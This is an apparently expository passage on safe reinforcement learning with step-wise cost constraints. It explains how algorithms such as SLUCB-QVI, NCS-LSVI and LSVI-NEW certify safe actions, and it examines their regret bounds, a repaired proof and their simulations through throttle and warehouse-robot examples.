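For example, a learner can press a throttle by any amount $a$ between 0 and 1. The problem has one state and one step per episode. The reward is $a$, and the cost is $\gamma a$, with a limit of 0.3. The true $\gamma$ is 0.5, but the learner knows only that it is at most 1. The known safe action is $a=0$, which has zero cost.

At first the learner has to allow for $\gamma=1$, so it certifies only values of $a$ up to 0.3. Once it learns from cost readings in this range that $\gamma$ is at most 0.6, it can certify values up to 0.5, because $0.6\times0.5=0.3$. Further readings let it certify values closer to the true boundary at 0.6.

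SLUCB-QVI does this with regularized least squares. After trying actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and reading costs $z_1,\dots,z_n$, the learner computes

$$\hat\gamma=\frac{\sum_j a_j z_j}{\lambda+\sum_j a_j^2}$$

and certifies an action $a$ if

$$\Big(\hat\gamma+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{\lambda+\sum_j a_j^2}}\Big)\,a\le 0.3$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the estimate stable when there is little data, and $\beta$ sets how cautious the learner is. If both are 1 and there is no data yet, the bracket equals 1, which matches the learner's initial knowledge. Bringing the bracket down to 0.6 takes just under 1,000 readings at $a=0.3$, assuming the readings average out to the true cost. The learner needs fewer if it takes larger actions as the certified range grows, because these give more information about $\gamma$.

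With many features the learner splits $\phi(s,a)$ into two parts. One points in the same direction as the safe action's features, and the other, $\phi^{\perp}(s,a)$, is at right angles to them. The safe action's known cost settles the first part, so the learner needs to estimate only the second. It certifies an action if

$$\underbrace{\rho(s,a)\,\tau_h(s)}_{\text{known}}+\underbrace{\big\langle\hat\gamma^k_{h,s},\phi^{\perp}(s,a)\big\rangle}_{\text{estimated}}+\underbrace{\beta\,\big\lVert\phi^{\perp}(s,a)\big\rVert_{(A^k_{h,s})^{-1}}}_{\text{margin of error}}\le\tau$$

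Here the first part is $\rho(s,a)$ times the safe action's features. The matrix $A^k_{h,s}$ corresponds to $\lambda+\sum_j a_j^2$ and grows with the data, so the margin of error is small in directions that the learner has tried often. For the safe action, the second part is zero and the left side is its known cost, so the learner always has at least one certified action. With high probability, every action it certifies is safe.

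### Why the safe actions must be connected

Now suppose the throttle has only two settings, 0 and 0.5. The 0.5 setting is safe, since its cost is 0.25. But the learner has to allow for a cost of up to 0.5, which is above the limit, so it stays at 0. Readings at 0 add nothing to either sum in the formula, because the cost there is 0 whatever $\gamma$ is. The learner therefore never certifies the better setting and loses a reward of 0.5 in every episode, or 5,000 over 10,000 episodes, so its regret grows linearly.

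Amani and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the available features are star-convex around the safe action. For every available action with features $x$ and every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, there must also be an action with features

$$\alpha x+(1-\alpha)\,\phi(s,a_0(s))$$

Star-convexity means that the learner can move from the safe action towards any other action in steps as small as it likes. A throttle that moves smoothly satisfies this, but a choice between passing a pillar on the left or on the right may not, because nothing in between is safe, or even possible. Earlier work on safe linear bandits made the stronger assumption of full convexity, which requires a straight path between every two actions.

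A second algorithm, RSLUCB-QVI, replaces the smooth path with randomization. With the two-setting throttle, the learner could choose 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. Its expected cost would be at most 0.3 even if $\gamma$ were 1, and it would soon learn the true $\gamma$ from its readings at 0.5. But if $\gamma$ were 1, the learner would exceed the limit by 0.2 in six episodes out of ten. RSLUCB-QVI limits only the expected cost of the random choice in each state, so it doesn't strictly satisfy a step-wise constraint.

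### A larger bonus for exploration

Certifying actions keeps the learner safe, but it still has to choose among them. SLUCB-QVI works backwards from the last step and estimates a Q-value for each state and action, meaning the reward from taking the action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. It fits the weights $w_h^k$ by least squares and adds a bonus for uncertainty:

$$Q_h^k(s,a)=\min\Big\{\big\langle w_h^k,\phi(s,a)\big\rangle+\kappa_h(s)\,\beta\,\lVert\phi(s,a)\rVert_{(A_h^k)^{-1}},\;H\Big\}$$

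The matrix $A_h^k$ summarizes the features of all actions tried so far at step $h$. During the episode, the learner takes the certified action with the highest Q-value in each state it reaches.

LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear MDPs without safety limits, uses the same formula with $\kappa=1$. Its bonus is just large enough that, with high probability, the estimates never fall below the true values. The learner then either earns the value it estimated or discovers that the estimate was too high. With a safety limit, this bonus is too small. If the best safe action is not yet certified, the best certified action may have a mediocre estimated value, and the learner has little incentive to explore in the direction of the best action.

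Amani and colleagues calculate how large the bonus must be. Let $m=\tau-\tau_h(s)$ be the safety margin, $u$ the margin of error for the cost of the best safe action, and $Q^*$ that action's true Q-value. Thanks to star-convexity the learner can go part of the way from the safe action to the best one. It can certify at least the fraction

$$\alpha=\frac{m}{m+2u}$$

of the distance. The estimated value at that point, including the bonus, is at least $\alpha\,(Q^*+(\kappa-1)u)$, or $H$ if that is lower. For the estimate to reach $Q^*$, we therefore need

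$$m\,(\kappa-1)\,u\ge 2u\,Q^*$$

Because $Q^*$ is never more than $H$, it is enough to set

$$\kappa_h(s)=\frac{2H}{\tau-\tau_h(s)}+1$$

For an episode of three steps, $\kappa$ is 13 with a margin of 0.5 and 121 with a margin of 0.05. A known safe action close to the limit is as safe as any other, but it makes learning much less efficient.

The regret bound that Amani and colleagues state is of order

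$$\kappa\sqrt{d^3H^3T},\qquad T=KH$$

leaving out logarithmic factors, with $\kappa$ now the largest value over all states and steps. Apart from $\kappa$, this matches the bound for LSVI-UCB. Average regret per episode therefore tends to zero, and with high probability no step ever breaks the limit.

The safe action's features make this possible. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Linear CMDPs* (2025) explains that such methods use these features to limit how often the learner falls back on the safe action. It adds that the approach is hard to extend to constraints on a whole episode, since these apply to policies instead of single actions.

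### Two simulations by Amani and colleagues

In the first simulation, Amani and colleagues ran SLUCB-QVI on randomly generated problems with five features, three steps per episode and a cost limit of 0.5. They averaged the results over 20 runs of 10,000 episodes each.

| Learner | Result |
|---|---|
| LSVI-UCB, told the true cost weights | more reward than SLUCB-QVI |
| LSVI-UCB, not told them, with a penalty on cost | fewer violations but less reward as the penalty rises |
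| SLUCB-QVI | no violations |

The comparison with the penalty is fairer, since neither learner knew the true costs. It shows that a designer with a certified set doesn't have to tune a penalty or trade violations against reward. However, Amani and colleagues tuned $\beta$ instead of using the theorem's value, which includes an unspecified constant. If that constant were 1, $\beta$ would be at least 61 in this experiment, and the bonus alone would exceed 3, the highest possible reward per episode, in all 10,000 episodes, leaving the learner almost no basis for preferring one action to another.

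The simulation also used simplified action sets, because finding the certified action with the highest Q-value can be computationally intractable even if the full set of features is convex. Each set consisted of 100 straight lines leading out from the safe action, which made the search manageable.

The second simulation tested the randomized algorithm, RSLUCB-QVI, on Frozen Lake, a 10-by-10 grid that an agent has to cross without entering a dangerous square. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and to each side with probability 0.05. RSLUCB-QVI performed about as well as CISR, a method in which a teacher steps in to help the agent choose safe actions, but used 1,000 steps per episode instead of CISR's 10,000.

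But the cost of a move in this simulation was the probability of landing on a dangerous square, and the limit was 0.1. An agent that used the full allowance on ten moves in a row would land on a dangerous square at least once about 65 per cent of the time. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about strict step-wise safety.

### An error in the regret proof

Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, found that the proof of the regret bound was wrong. The error concerns how the learner estimates reward, so it doesn't affect the safety guarantee, which depends only on the cost estimates.

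To estimate Q-values at step $h$, the learner needs the value of the states that come next:

$$V_{h+1}^k(s)=\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}_{h+1}^k(s)}Q_{h+1}^k(s,a)$$

where $\mathcal{A}_{h+1}^k(s)$ is the certified set. The learner computes this function from its past experience and then uses the same experience to estimate the function's average after each action. Standard error bounds hold for a function that someone fixed before seeing the data. A function chosen afterwards could happen to fit the noise, and its true average might be quite different.

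The usual remedy is to bound the error for every function that the learner could end up with. We choose a finite list of functions in advance so that every possible $V_{h+1}^k$ is within a small distance $\eta$ of one on the list. Such a list is called an $\eta$-cover, and the size of the smallest one is the covering number. For example, the five points 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 cover all numbers from 0 to 1 to within 0.1. If an error bound holds for all functions on the list at once, it nearly holds for the learner's function too. A longer list requires wider error bounds, but only in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of its length, so the list can be very long before the bounds become too wide to be useful.

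Without safety limits, the learner always maximizes over the same actions. If two Q-functions differ by at most $\eta$ everywhere, their maxima do too, so a cover for the Q-functions also gives a cover for the values. Amani and colleagues relied on a result of this kind, but in their algorithm the certified set changes with the data. Two learners can have identical Q-values but different certified sets, and therefore very different values.

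The difference can be large when the throttle's range has a gap. Suppose the throttle can be set anywhere from 0 to 1/3 or from 2/3 to 1, and the limit is again 0.3. If the learner's upper bound on $\gamma$ is 0.45, it can certify $a=2/3$ because $0.45\times 2/3=0.3$. If the bound is 0.451, it can't, and the best action it can certify is $a=1/3$. Raising the bound by 0.001 therefore halves the value, even though the Q-function (here $a$) is the same.

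Roknilamouki and colleagues extended this kind of example to many states, numbered $s=1,2,3,\dots$, with cost $\gamma s a$, so the jump happens at a different $\gamma$ in each state. For each state one can pick a $\gamma$ such that any two of the resulting value functions differ by at least 1/3 somewhere. No single function can then be closer than 1/6 to two of them, so any cover finer than 1/6 needs at least as many functions as there are states. With infinitely many states, no finite cover can be this fine.

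### The repair for star-convex sets

If the throttle can vary continuously, the jump disappears, and changing the bound from 0.45 to 0.451 lowers the best certified action only from 0.667 to 0.665. Roknilamouki and colleagues based a proof technique called Objective-Constraint Decomposition on this observation.

Take two value functions, $V_1$ and $V_2$, which can differ both in how they score actions and in which actions they allow. The technique adds a third function, $V_3$, that scores actions as $V_1$ does but allows the same actions as $V_2$. Then

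$$|V_1(s)-V_2(s)|\le|V_1(s)-V_3(s)|+|V_3(s)-V_2(s)|$$

The same actions are allowed for $V_3$ and $V_2$, so the old argument for a fixed action set works for the last term. For $V_1$ and $V_3$, actions are scored in the same way, but different ones are allowed. Let $\Delta$ measure how much the two safety constraints differ. If we move the best action under $V_1$ towards the safe action until only the fraction $\tau/(\tau+\Delta)$ of the distance remains, the resulting action exists because of star-convexity, and it is allowed for $V_3$. If $\Delta$ is small, the two actions have almost the same value because they are close together.

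In the throttle example, suppose $V_1$ uses an upper bound of 0.5 on $\gamma$ and $V_2$ uses 0.51. The best action under the 0.5 bound is 0.6. Scaling it back by a factor of $0.3/0.31$ gives about 0.581, whose cost under the 0.51 bound is about 0.296. This is within the limit and reduces the reward by less than 0.02.

With this repair, Roknilamouki and colleagues obtain a regret bound of order

$$\Big(1+\frac1\tau\Big)\sqrt{\log\!\big(\tfrac1\tau\big)\,d^3H^4K}$$

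They measure costs relative to the safe action, so $\tau$ in this formula is the safety margin. The factor $\sqrt{\log(1/\tau)}$ is new, and arises because a smaller margin requires a finer cover. It grows slowly. When the margin shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001, this factor rises from about 1.5 to 2.6, while $1/\tau$ rises from 10 to 1,000. The central claim of Amani and colleagues, that a learner can avoid all violations and still have regret that grows like $\sqrt{K}$, therefore still holds for star-convex sets.

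### NCS-LSVI, for sets with gaps

The throttle with a gap still needs a different algorithm. NCS-LSVI (Non-Convex Safe Least Squares Value Iteration), also by Roknilamouki and colleagues, adds a phase of cautious exploration before the learner starts to look for reward. This phase stops the certified set from changing abruptly later, which limits the covering number. Safe-LUCB, the 2019 bandit algorithm, also explores first, but it does so to bring the best action into the certified set.

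The algorithm replaces star-convexity with the Local Point Assumption, which has two parts:

- All features within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the safe action's features must be available, in every direction that the linear model allows.
- If the cost of an action lies between $\tau-\iota$ and $\tau$, for some small $\iota$, the learner must be able to move from that action straight towards the safe one until the cost has fallen to $\tau-\iota$.

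Elsewhere the set can have any shape, including one with gaps. Suppose the throttle allows values from $-0.1$ to 0.1 and from 0.5 to 1, where a negative value has a lower cost than the safe action. The first part holds because the throttle can move a little in both directions from 0. The second holds with $\iota=0.05$ because the actions with a cost between 0.25 and 0.3 run from 0.5 to 0.6, and all of them are available.

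In the first $K'$ episodes, the learner picks actions at random from those at distance $\epsilon$ from the safe action. These are safe because $\epsilon$ is so small that the cost can't reach the limit, whatever the weights are. On the throttle, readings at $-0.1$ and $0.1$ gradually narrow the range of possible values for $\gamma$. Once the readings establish that $\gamma$ is at most 0.6, the learner can certify 0.5 as safe and jump across the gap without having tried any action in between.

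After this phase, with high probability, the learner has certified every available action whose cost is at most $\tau-\iota/2$. Only actions very close to the limit remain in doubt, and for these the second part of the assumption guarantees a smooth path, so small changes in the estimates can no longer add or remove a distant group of actions. The repaired proof then works, and the learner continues much as in SLUCB-QVI, with one bonus for uncertainty about reward and another for uncertainty about safety.

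The first phase can take a long time because the learner gets little information from small steps away from the safe action. If each cost reading has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the learner needs about 400 readings at $a=0.1$ to estimate $\gamma$ to within 0.1 (two standard errors). At $a=0.3$ it would need about 45. In the theorem, the phase's length grows in proportion to $1/(\epsilon^2\iota^2)$ when $\epsilon$ and $\iota$ are small, so halving either one makes the phase four times as long. Roknilamouki and colleagues say in the slides for their conference talk that they don't know whether such a long phase is unavoidable.

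The first part of the assumption also excludes some natural choices of safe action. If the learner can move away from the safe action in every direction, some directions must lower the cost, unless all actions have the same cost. The safe action therefore can't be the one with the lowest cost. For many machines the obvious safe action is to stand still, which may well have the lowest cost.

### The merging-traffic simulation

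Roknilamouki and colleagues tested NCS-LSVI on a simulated car that joins a main road as another car approaches. The learner's car can let the other car pass or accelerate and merge ahead of it. Merging ahead is better because the reward depends on how far the learner's car gets in three time steps. At the start of an episode, a separate collision-avoidance module blocks speeds between 1/16 and 1/4, which splits the remaining actions into a slow group and a fast group.

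The learner doesn't know how strongly the car responds to its controls, so accelerating could take the car out of its lane. The car's position across the road must stay between $-0.3$ and $1/3$. The seed is a cautious driving policy that aims for a speed of 0.001. The simulation used $\epsilon=0.1$ and an exploration phase of 1, 300 or 2,000 episodes.

The car stayed in its lane throughout, for every length of exploration phase they tested. With 2,000 exploration episodes, regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes, and the learner found the best policy. In a second test, Roknilamouki and colleagues removed the other car and the collision module, which made the action set star-convex. Regret again grew more slowly than the number of episodes, this time without an exploration phase, as the theory predicts.

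These results fit the theory but don't test it very hard. The plots don't compare NCS-LSVI with any other algorithm. The appendix gives the total number of episodes as 1,000, which can't be right for a run with 2,000 exploration episodes. According to the plain-language summary of *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, the system completed every route without a collision. But the collision module was trained beforehand, and the learner only had to learn to stay in its lane. To repeat this on a real road, a designer would need both a safe driving policy and a reliable collision module before learning began.

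The simulation also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Its six features are the car's position and speed in each of two directions, plus two controls. Each state fixes the position and speed, so only the two controls can vary, but the Local Point Assumption requires variation in five dimensions. The exploration phase was also much shorter than the theorem requires. With six features, three steps and $\epsilon=0.1$, the minimum is more than 19,000 episodes of cautious exploration, even at the highest failure probability the theorem allows.

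## LSVI-NEW, which starts from a known safe graph

SLUCB-QVI needs a safe action in every state, and the Ledge in the warehouse has none. Shi and colleagues designed LSVI-NEW (Least-Square Value Iteration by lookiNg ahEad and peeking backWard) for problems with such states. The learner instead gets a small safe graph to start from and a list of the states that each action can lead to.

### Why a safe present step is not enough

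An action can make harm unavoidable several steps before the harm occurs. Shi and colleagues sketch a six-step process with one unsafe state, at step 5. At step 3, the learner can choose an action that is harmless in itself but leads to the unsafe state whatever the learner does at step 4. A learner that checks only the cost of its current action accepts this one and discovers the danger too late to avoid it.

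Under the paper's definitions, an action is unsafe if any move it can produce breaks the limit, and a state is unsafe if all its actions are unsafe. Both definitions cover only a single step, so the state at step 4 does not count as unsafe even though it is a dead end. The learner has to look ahead to discover that.

### What the learner is told

LSVI-NEW uses a linear mixture model, in which the features describe a whole move, including the state where it ends:

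$$P_h(s'\mid s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a,s'),\mu_h\rangle,\qquad c_h(s,a,s')=\langle\phi(s,a,s'),\gamma_h\rangle$$

The weights $\mu_h$ and $\gamma_h$ are unknown. Shi and colleagues chose this model over the linear MDP of SLUCB-QVI because, they say, every state in a linear MDP is eventually reachable from every other. This does not hold in general, since any finite process, including the warehouse, is a linear MDP if each state-action pair has its own feature.

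Before the first episode, the learner knows:

- the features, the cost limit $\tau$, the starting state and the full reward function;
- upper bounds on the noise and on the size of the unknown weights, and a smoothness constant described below;
- a seed, meaning a safe graph that begins at the starting state, with the cost $c_h^0$ of one of its moves at each step;
- the successor set of every state and action at every step.

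It doesn't know how likely each successor is, or any cost apart from those $c_h^0$.

The seed has to be closed, meaning that if it contains an action, it must also contain every state the action can lead to and a safe way to continue from each one. "Take the ramp, then idle on the Platform" is not a valid seed, because the ramp sometimes ends on the Ledge.

### The argument for known successor sets

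The aisle shows why Shi and colleagues consider this knowledge necessary. Suppose the robot is sure that driving into the aisle has a cost of 0.3, but can't rule out that doing so sometimes lands it on the Ledge. It could find out only by driving in, which a strictly safe learner isn't allowed to do. So it waits at the Dock forever and loses a reward of 0.4 per episode, or 4,000 over 10,000 episodes. If it assumed the aisle was safe, it would have to assume the same of the ramp, because it can't tell the two apart before its first trip.

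This argument is informal, and it supports a somewhat weaker requirement than the paper's. For safety, the successor sets only have to include every successor that actually occurs. An extra state in a set does no harm if the learner can certify it as safe or if the action isn't worth taking. The argument also assumes that no violations are acceptable; a learner that is allowed some mistakes can learn the successor sets from experience.

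### From the seed to a larger safe graph

LSVI-NEW stays inside the seed for its first $K'$ episodes and collects cost readings. Before acting in each later episode, it recalculates which states and actions are safe and estimates how much reward each safe action will bring.

It starts with an upper bound on the cost of each move:

$$\tilde c_h(s,a,s')=\rho\,c_h^0+\langle\hat\gamma_h,\phi^{\perp}\rangle+\beta\,\lVert\phi^{\perp}\rVert_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}$$

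The three terms have the same roles as in SLUCB-QVI, but $\rho$ and $\phi^{\perp}$ come from comparing the features of the whole move $(s,a,s')$ with those of the known seed move.

The learner then works backwards from the last step. Writing $\mathcal{S}_h(s,a)$ for the successor set, it certifies action $a$ in state $s$ if two conditions hold:

$$\max_{s'\in\mathcal{S}_h(s,a)}\tilde c_h(s,a,s')\le\tau\qquad\text{and}\qquad\mathcal{S}_h(s,a)\subseteq\hat{\mathcal{S}}_{h+1}$$

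This is the recursion we ran on the warehouse earlier, with upper bounds in place of the true costs. The set $\hat{\mathcal{S}}_{h+1}$ contains the states the learner has already certified for the next step.

The table shows the warehouse with invented upper bounds for an early and a later episode. In the paper's model, the last step has a state but no action, so each cost at step 2 depends only on the state.

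| | True cost | Upper bound, early | Upper bound, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2: Dock | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 2: Aisle | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Step 2: Platform | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Step 2: Ledge | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Step 1: wait | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Step 1: aisle | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Step 1: ramp | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.3 |

In the early episode, the robot certifies the Dock and the Platform for step 2 because their bounds are below 0.5. At step 1, all three actions have acceptable costs, so they meet the first condition. Waiting also meets the second, because it leads back to the Dock. Driving into the aisle fails the second condition because the robot has not yet certified the Aisle, and the ramp fails it because it can lead to the Ledge, which is also uncertified, so the robot waits.

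By the later episode, the bound for the Aisle has fallen to 0.3, so the robot certifies that state and may drive in. The ramp still fails, and with high probability it always will, because a valid upper bound for the Ledge can't be below 0.9.

### When the Ledge is missing from the list

Now suppose whoever wrote the successor sets never saw the robot slip, and listed the Platform as the ramp's only successor. In the early episode, the ramp's bound of 0.45 is within the limit and the Platform is certified, so both conditions hold and the robot certifies the ramp before the aisle. Because the ramp also brings the most reward, the robot will soon take it in almost every episode.

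When a trip ends on the Ledge, LSVI-NEW can't choose an action because none is certified there. The robot's readings confirm that the Ledge is costly, but LSVI-NEW never revises the successor sets, so it keeps certifying the ramp. If the robot takes the ramp in all of 10,000 episodes, it lands on the Ledge about 500 times, for a total violation of about 200.

### Four bonuses for exploration

Like SLUCB-QVI, LSVI-NEW makes up for its limited choice of certified actions with optimism about reward. It adds four bonuses to the estimated value of each certified action:

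$$Q_h(s,a)=\min\big\{H,\; r_h(s,a)+\langle \hat w_h,\phi_V(s,a)\rangle+b_1+b_2+b_3+b_4\big\}$$

The term with $\hat w_h$ estimates the reward still to come. The bonus $b_1$ is the standard one for uncertainty about transition probabilities. The others are for uncertainty about cost:

- $b_2$ covers the current move, taking the successor for which the uncertainty is greatest.
- $b_3$ covers the future, taking the greatest uncertainty anywhere in the graphs that could follow from the current state.
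- $b_4$ covers the past, through the uncertainty about the first move of the episode.

The early episode in the warehouse shows why $b_2$ isn't enough. Entering the aisle was already known to have a low cost, but uncertainty about the next step held the robot back. More data on the first step would not have helped. The bonus $b_3$ therefore rewards choices that lead towards parts of the graph where costs are still uncertain.

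Shi and colleagues add the bonus $b_4$ to make the regret proof work. Such proofs usually show that the learner's estimated value is at least the best policy's true value in every state. Here the learner and the best policy may go through entirely different states, depending on their first moves, so there may be no shared state to compare. The proof therefore uses two claims. In a shared state, the estimate must be at least the true value. If the best policy visits a state that the learner hasn't yet found, the learner's estimate for its own substitute state must be at least the true value of the missed one. The bonus $b_4$ raises the estimate enough for this second claim to hold. At later steps it is the same for every action, so it hardly affects the choice there, but it raises the values that the learner passes back to earlier steps.

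The bonuses can be hard to compute. Computing $b_3$ requires searching over every graph that could follow from a state, but the paper allows infinitely many states and doesn't explain how to do this search.

### The guarantees

For any failure probability $p$ that the designer chooses, LSVI-NEW respects the limit at every step of every episode with probability at least $1-p$. The proof follows the backward pass. At the last step, a certified state is within the limit because its upper bound is. At each earlier step, a certified action is within the limit and leads only to certified states, so safety carries over from one step to the one before. This guarantee allows random transitions, unlike SafeMDP's, and dead ends, unlike SLUCB-QVI's. It still requires the successor sets to be correct and the costs to be linear in the features.

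For regret, Shi and colleagues state a bound of order

$$\frac{dH^3\sqrt{dK}}{\Delta_c},\qquad \Delta_c=\tau-\max_h c_h^0-\Delta_\phi$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. $\Delta_c$ is the safety margin after a deduction. $\Delta_\phi$ is an upper limit on how much the cost of an action can vary with where it leads. With a limit of 0.5, a seed cost of at most 0.1 and a $\Delta_\phi$ of 0.2, a margin of 0.2 remains. If the margin shrinks to 0.02, the bound becomes ten times as large, and the learner needs a hundred times as many episodes to guarantee the same average regret. Without safety limits, the corresponding bound for this model is of order $dH^2\sqrt{K}$.

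The deduction can be very large. The paper defines $\Delta_\phi$ as

$$\Delta_\phi=L\cdot\max\,\lVert\phi(s,a,s')-\phi(s,a,s'')\rVert$$

where $s'$ and $s''$ are two successors of the same action and $L$ bounds the length of the weights. But the model uses the same features and the same $L$ for probabilities as for costs. It follows that $\Delta_\phi$ is at least the difference in probability between any two successors of one action. For the ramp this difference is $0.95-0.05=0.9$, so the margin is at most $0.5-0.1-0.9=-0.5$. The regret bound therefore does not apply to the warehouse, although the safety theorem does. A separate bound on the cost weights would probably ease the problem, but as published, the regret bound excludes any action with one very likely and one very unlikely outcome unless the limit is generous.

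The regret bound needs two more assumptions. One is star-convexity, which SLUCB-QVI also assumes, but here it applies to the features of moves. The warehouse violates this assumption too, because it has no action between waiting and driving into the aisle.

The other is a Lipschitz condition on rewards and transitions. If two safe choices have similar features, their rewards must be similar, and so must the features of whatever follows. Without the condition on rewards, the learner could certify an action very close to the best one and still receive far less reward. Without the condition on transitions, a slightly different steering angle at step 1 could send the robot down a different aisle, far from the best route for the rest of the episode. Either way, regret could grow in proportion to the number of steps.

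In the published version, the constant $\delta$ in this condition must be below 1. Taken literally, this excludes a seed that earns no reward, such as a robot standing still, when the best safe action earns some reward. The earlier version by Shi and colleagues allowed $\delta=1$, which admits such a seed.

### Two simulations

Besides its theoretical guarantees, the paper's published version reports two simulations. The first used randomly generated problems with five features, three steps per episode, 10,000 episodes and a cost limit of 0.5. In the second, a robot crossed a 10-by-10 map with rocks and cliffs in episodes of 100 steps, and sometimes veered off its chosen direction. Shi and colleagues compared LSVI-NEW with SLUCB-QVI, with UCRL, which has no safety limits, and with sMDP, an earlier safe method for deterministic transitions.

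| Method | Random problems: reward | Episodes with a violation | Robot: reward | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSVI-NEW | 1.53 | 0% | 53.6 | 0% |
| UCRL | 1.78 | 91% | 59.6 | 81% |
| SLUCB-QVI | 1.59 | 83% | 54.9 | 71% |
| sMDP | 0.85 | 0% | 33.1 | 0% |

When not every state had a safe action, SLUCB-QVI broke the limit in most episodes, and its reward was only 2 to 4 per cent higher than that of LSVI-NEW.

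The simulations don't test the theorem, however. Its formula for the first phase is

$$K'=4\beta D\sqrt{HK}\,\log(d/p)$$

where $D$ bounds the size of the features. The theorem's own conditions force $\beta D$ to be at least $H\sqrt d$, which is about 6.7 in the random problems. With a failure probability of 5 per cent, $K'$ is then more than 21,000 episodes, twice the length of the whole simulation, and a learner that followed the theorem would never have left the seed. Shi and colleagues don't report how long a first phase they used, what the seeds looked like or how much the results varied between runs.

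### What the lower bound proves

Shi and colleagues also give a lower bound, their Theorem 3. For any safe algorithm there are problems on which regret is at least

$$\max\Big\{\frac{dH\sqrt K}{16\sqrt2},\;\frac{H}{24\,\Delta_c^2}\Big\}$$

provided that $K$ is at least 32 times this amount. The first term applies even without safety limits. The second is the price of a small margin. With three steps per episode, it is 12.5 for a margin of 0.1 and 1,250 for a margin of 0.01.

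The second term doesn't grow with the number of episodes, so the theorem shows that a thin margin forces a certain fixed amount of regret. In the upper bound, the margin multiplies the regret at every horizon, but the theorem doesn't show that it must. The paper describes the two bounds as matching up to a factor of order $H^2\sqrt d$. For a fixed margin and many episodes, the gap also includes a factor of $1/\Delta_c$.

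The proof, in the appendix, compares two problems that differ in a single action. The learner's first action decides which chain of states it follows for the rest of the episode.

| First action | Reward per step | Cost in problem A | Cost in problem B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/8 | same as the seed | same as the seed |
| 2 | 1 | above the limit | above the limit |
| 3 | 0 | same as the seed | same as the seed |
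| 4 | 1/2 | $\tau+\Delta_c$ | $\tau-\Delta_c$ |

Action 4 is unsafe in A and is the best safe action in B. When $\Delta_c$ is small, its two possible costs are close together, and the learner needs many noisy readings to tell them apart. In the proof, the learner must try action 4 at least $1/(4\Delta_c^2)$ times in problem A, which is 25 times for a margin of 0.1 and 2,500 for a margin of 0.01. These trials then count as regret.

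But action 4 breaks the limit in problem A, so a safe learner may not try it there. Its reward is also higher than that of action 1, the best safe action in A, so each trial would lower the regret instead of raising it. The argument adapts a lower bound from *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020), where the limit applies to a policy's expected cost and not to each action taken. In that setting, a learner may gather readings by sometimes choosing an action above the limit and mixing it with lower-cost ones, which a strict step-wise constraint forbids.

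Under a strict limit, the learner gets the same data in both problems until it first tries action 4. If it is safe in A, it almost never tries action 4 in B either, so it loses 3/8 of a reward at every step there. Over 10,000 episodes of three steps each, its regret is about 11,000. The theorem's inequality therefore holds for these problems, but the cause is that no intermediate action lets the learner approach the unknown one safely, as with the two-setting throttle. The proof does not establish how regret depends on the margin when star-convexity holds, which is the case the upper bound covers.

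Roknilamouki and colleagues cite Theorem 3 for a different claim, that a safe algorithm with sublinear regret (regret that grows more slowly than the number of episodes) needs at least one known safe action in every state. The appendix doesn't support this. Both problems contain at least two safe first actions, and the proof doesn't cover the case where the learner knows none of them. Both also contain states with no safe action, such as those that follow action 2. The claim also contradicts LSVI-NEW's regret bound, since that algorithm is meant for problems in which some states have no safe action.

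A strictly safe learner needs a seed graph, meaning a safe first move and a safe way to continue from wherever that move leads. This graph may cover only a handful of states. In the problems that Roknilamouki and colleagues study, the learner can't avoid particular states, so it needs a safe action wherever it ends up. It may not need to be given one for each state separately, though, because their model uses the same cost weights everywhere, and readings from one state may be enough to certify an action in another.

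## Where such knowledge comes from, and why it is often missing

Shi and colleagues argue that their assumption of a known safe graph is realistic because a designer can take a seed from an existing strategy, or from trials that may have earned little reward. They credit this argument to earlier papers, including the one by Amani and colleagues, and give no example of their own.

### Places to look for a seed

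The argument works best for a machine that is already running. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* notes that engineers often tune a controller while it operates the real plant. The settings already in use are then a natural seed. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used this approach to tune the controller of a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a rotating arm has to keep upright. They started from one safe pair of controller settings and improved the controller significantly in 30 rounds, with no unsafe trial.

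A physical model lets the designer look for a seed in simulation, where failures do no harm. Tokmak and colleagues also trained policies for six simulated machines, including a lunar lander, without safety limits. They then altered the simulations, for example by adding wind, to imitate the move to the real world. The policies no longer performed best, but they were still safe and could serve as seeds.

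Knowledge of safe actions can also come from people and records. A worker could steer the warehouse robot into the aisle by remote control, and the logs of an older robot might contain hundreds of such trips. Either would suit LSVI-NEW, which can start from a small graph. But somebody had to make the first trip without knowing how it would end. In the two-button example, a log can identify the safe button only if someone has already pressed one. The learner's guarantee covers only its own steps, not the risk people took to produce the log.

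### States that nobody has visited

Wei and colleagues call it restrictive to assume that a safe action is known for every state or that a safe graph is known. An existing controller returns an action in any state, but experience supports that action only in states where the controller has operated, and a learner that explores will leave those states. If eight quantities describe a state and each can take ten values, there are 100 million states, and checking one per second would take more than three years.

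In some states, no safe action exists. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 15 metres from a wall and can't steer around it, it will hit the wall at more than 12 metres per second even with the brakes fully on. More data or a better expert would not help a designer find a safe action for this car. Xiong and colleagues name robot control and autonomous driving as applications where a safe action may not always exist.

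### Rare outcomes and different machines

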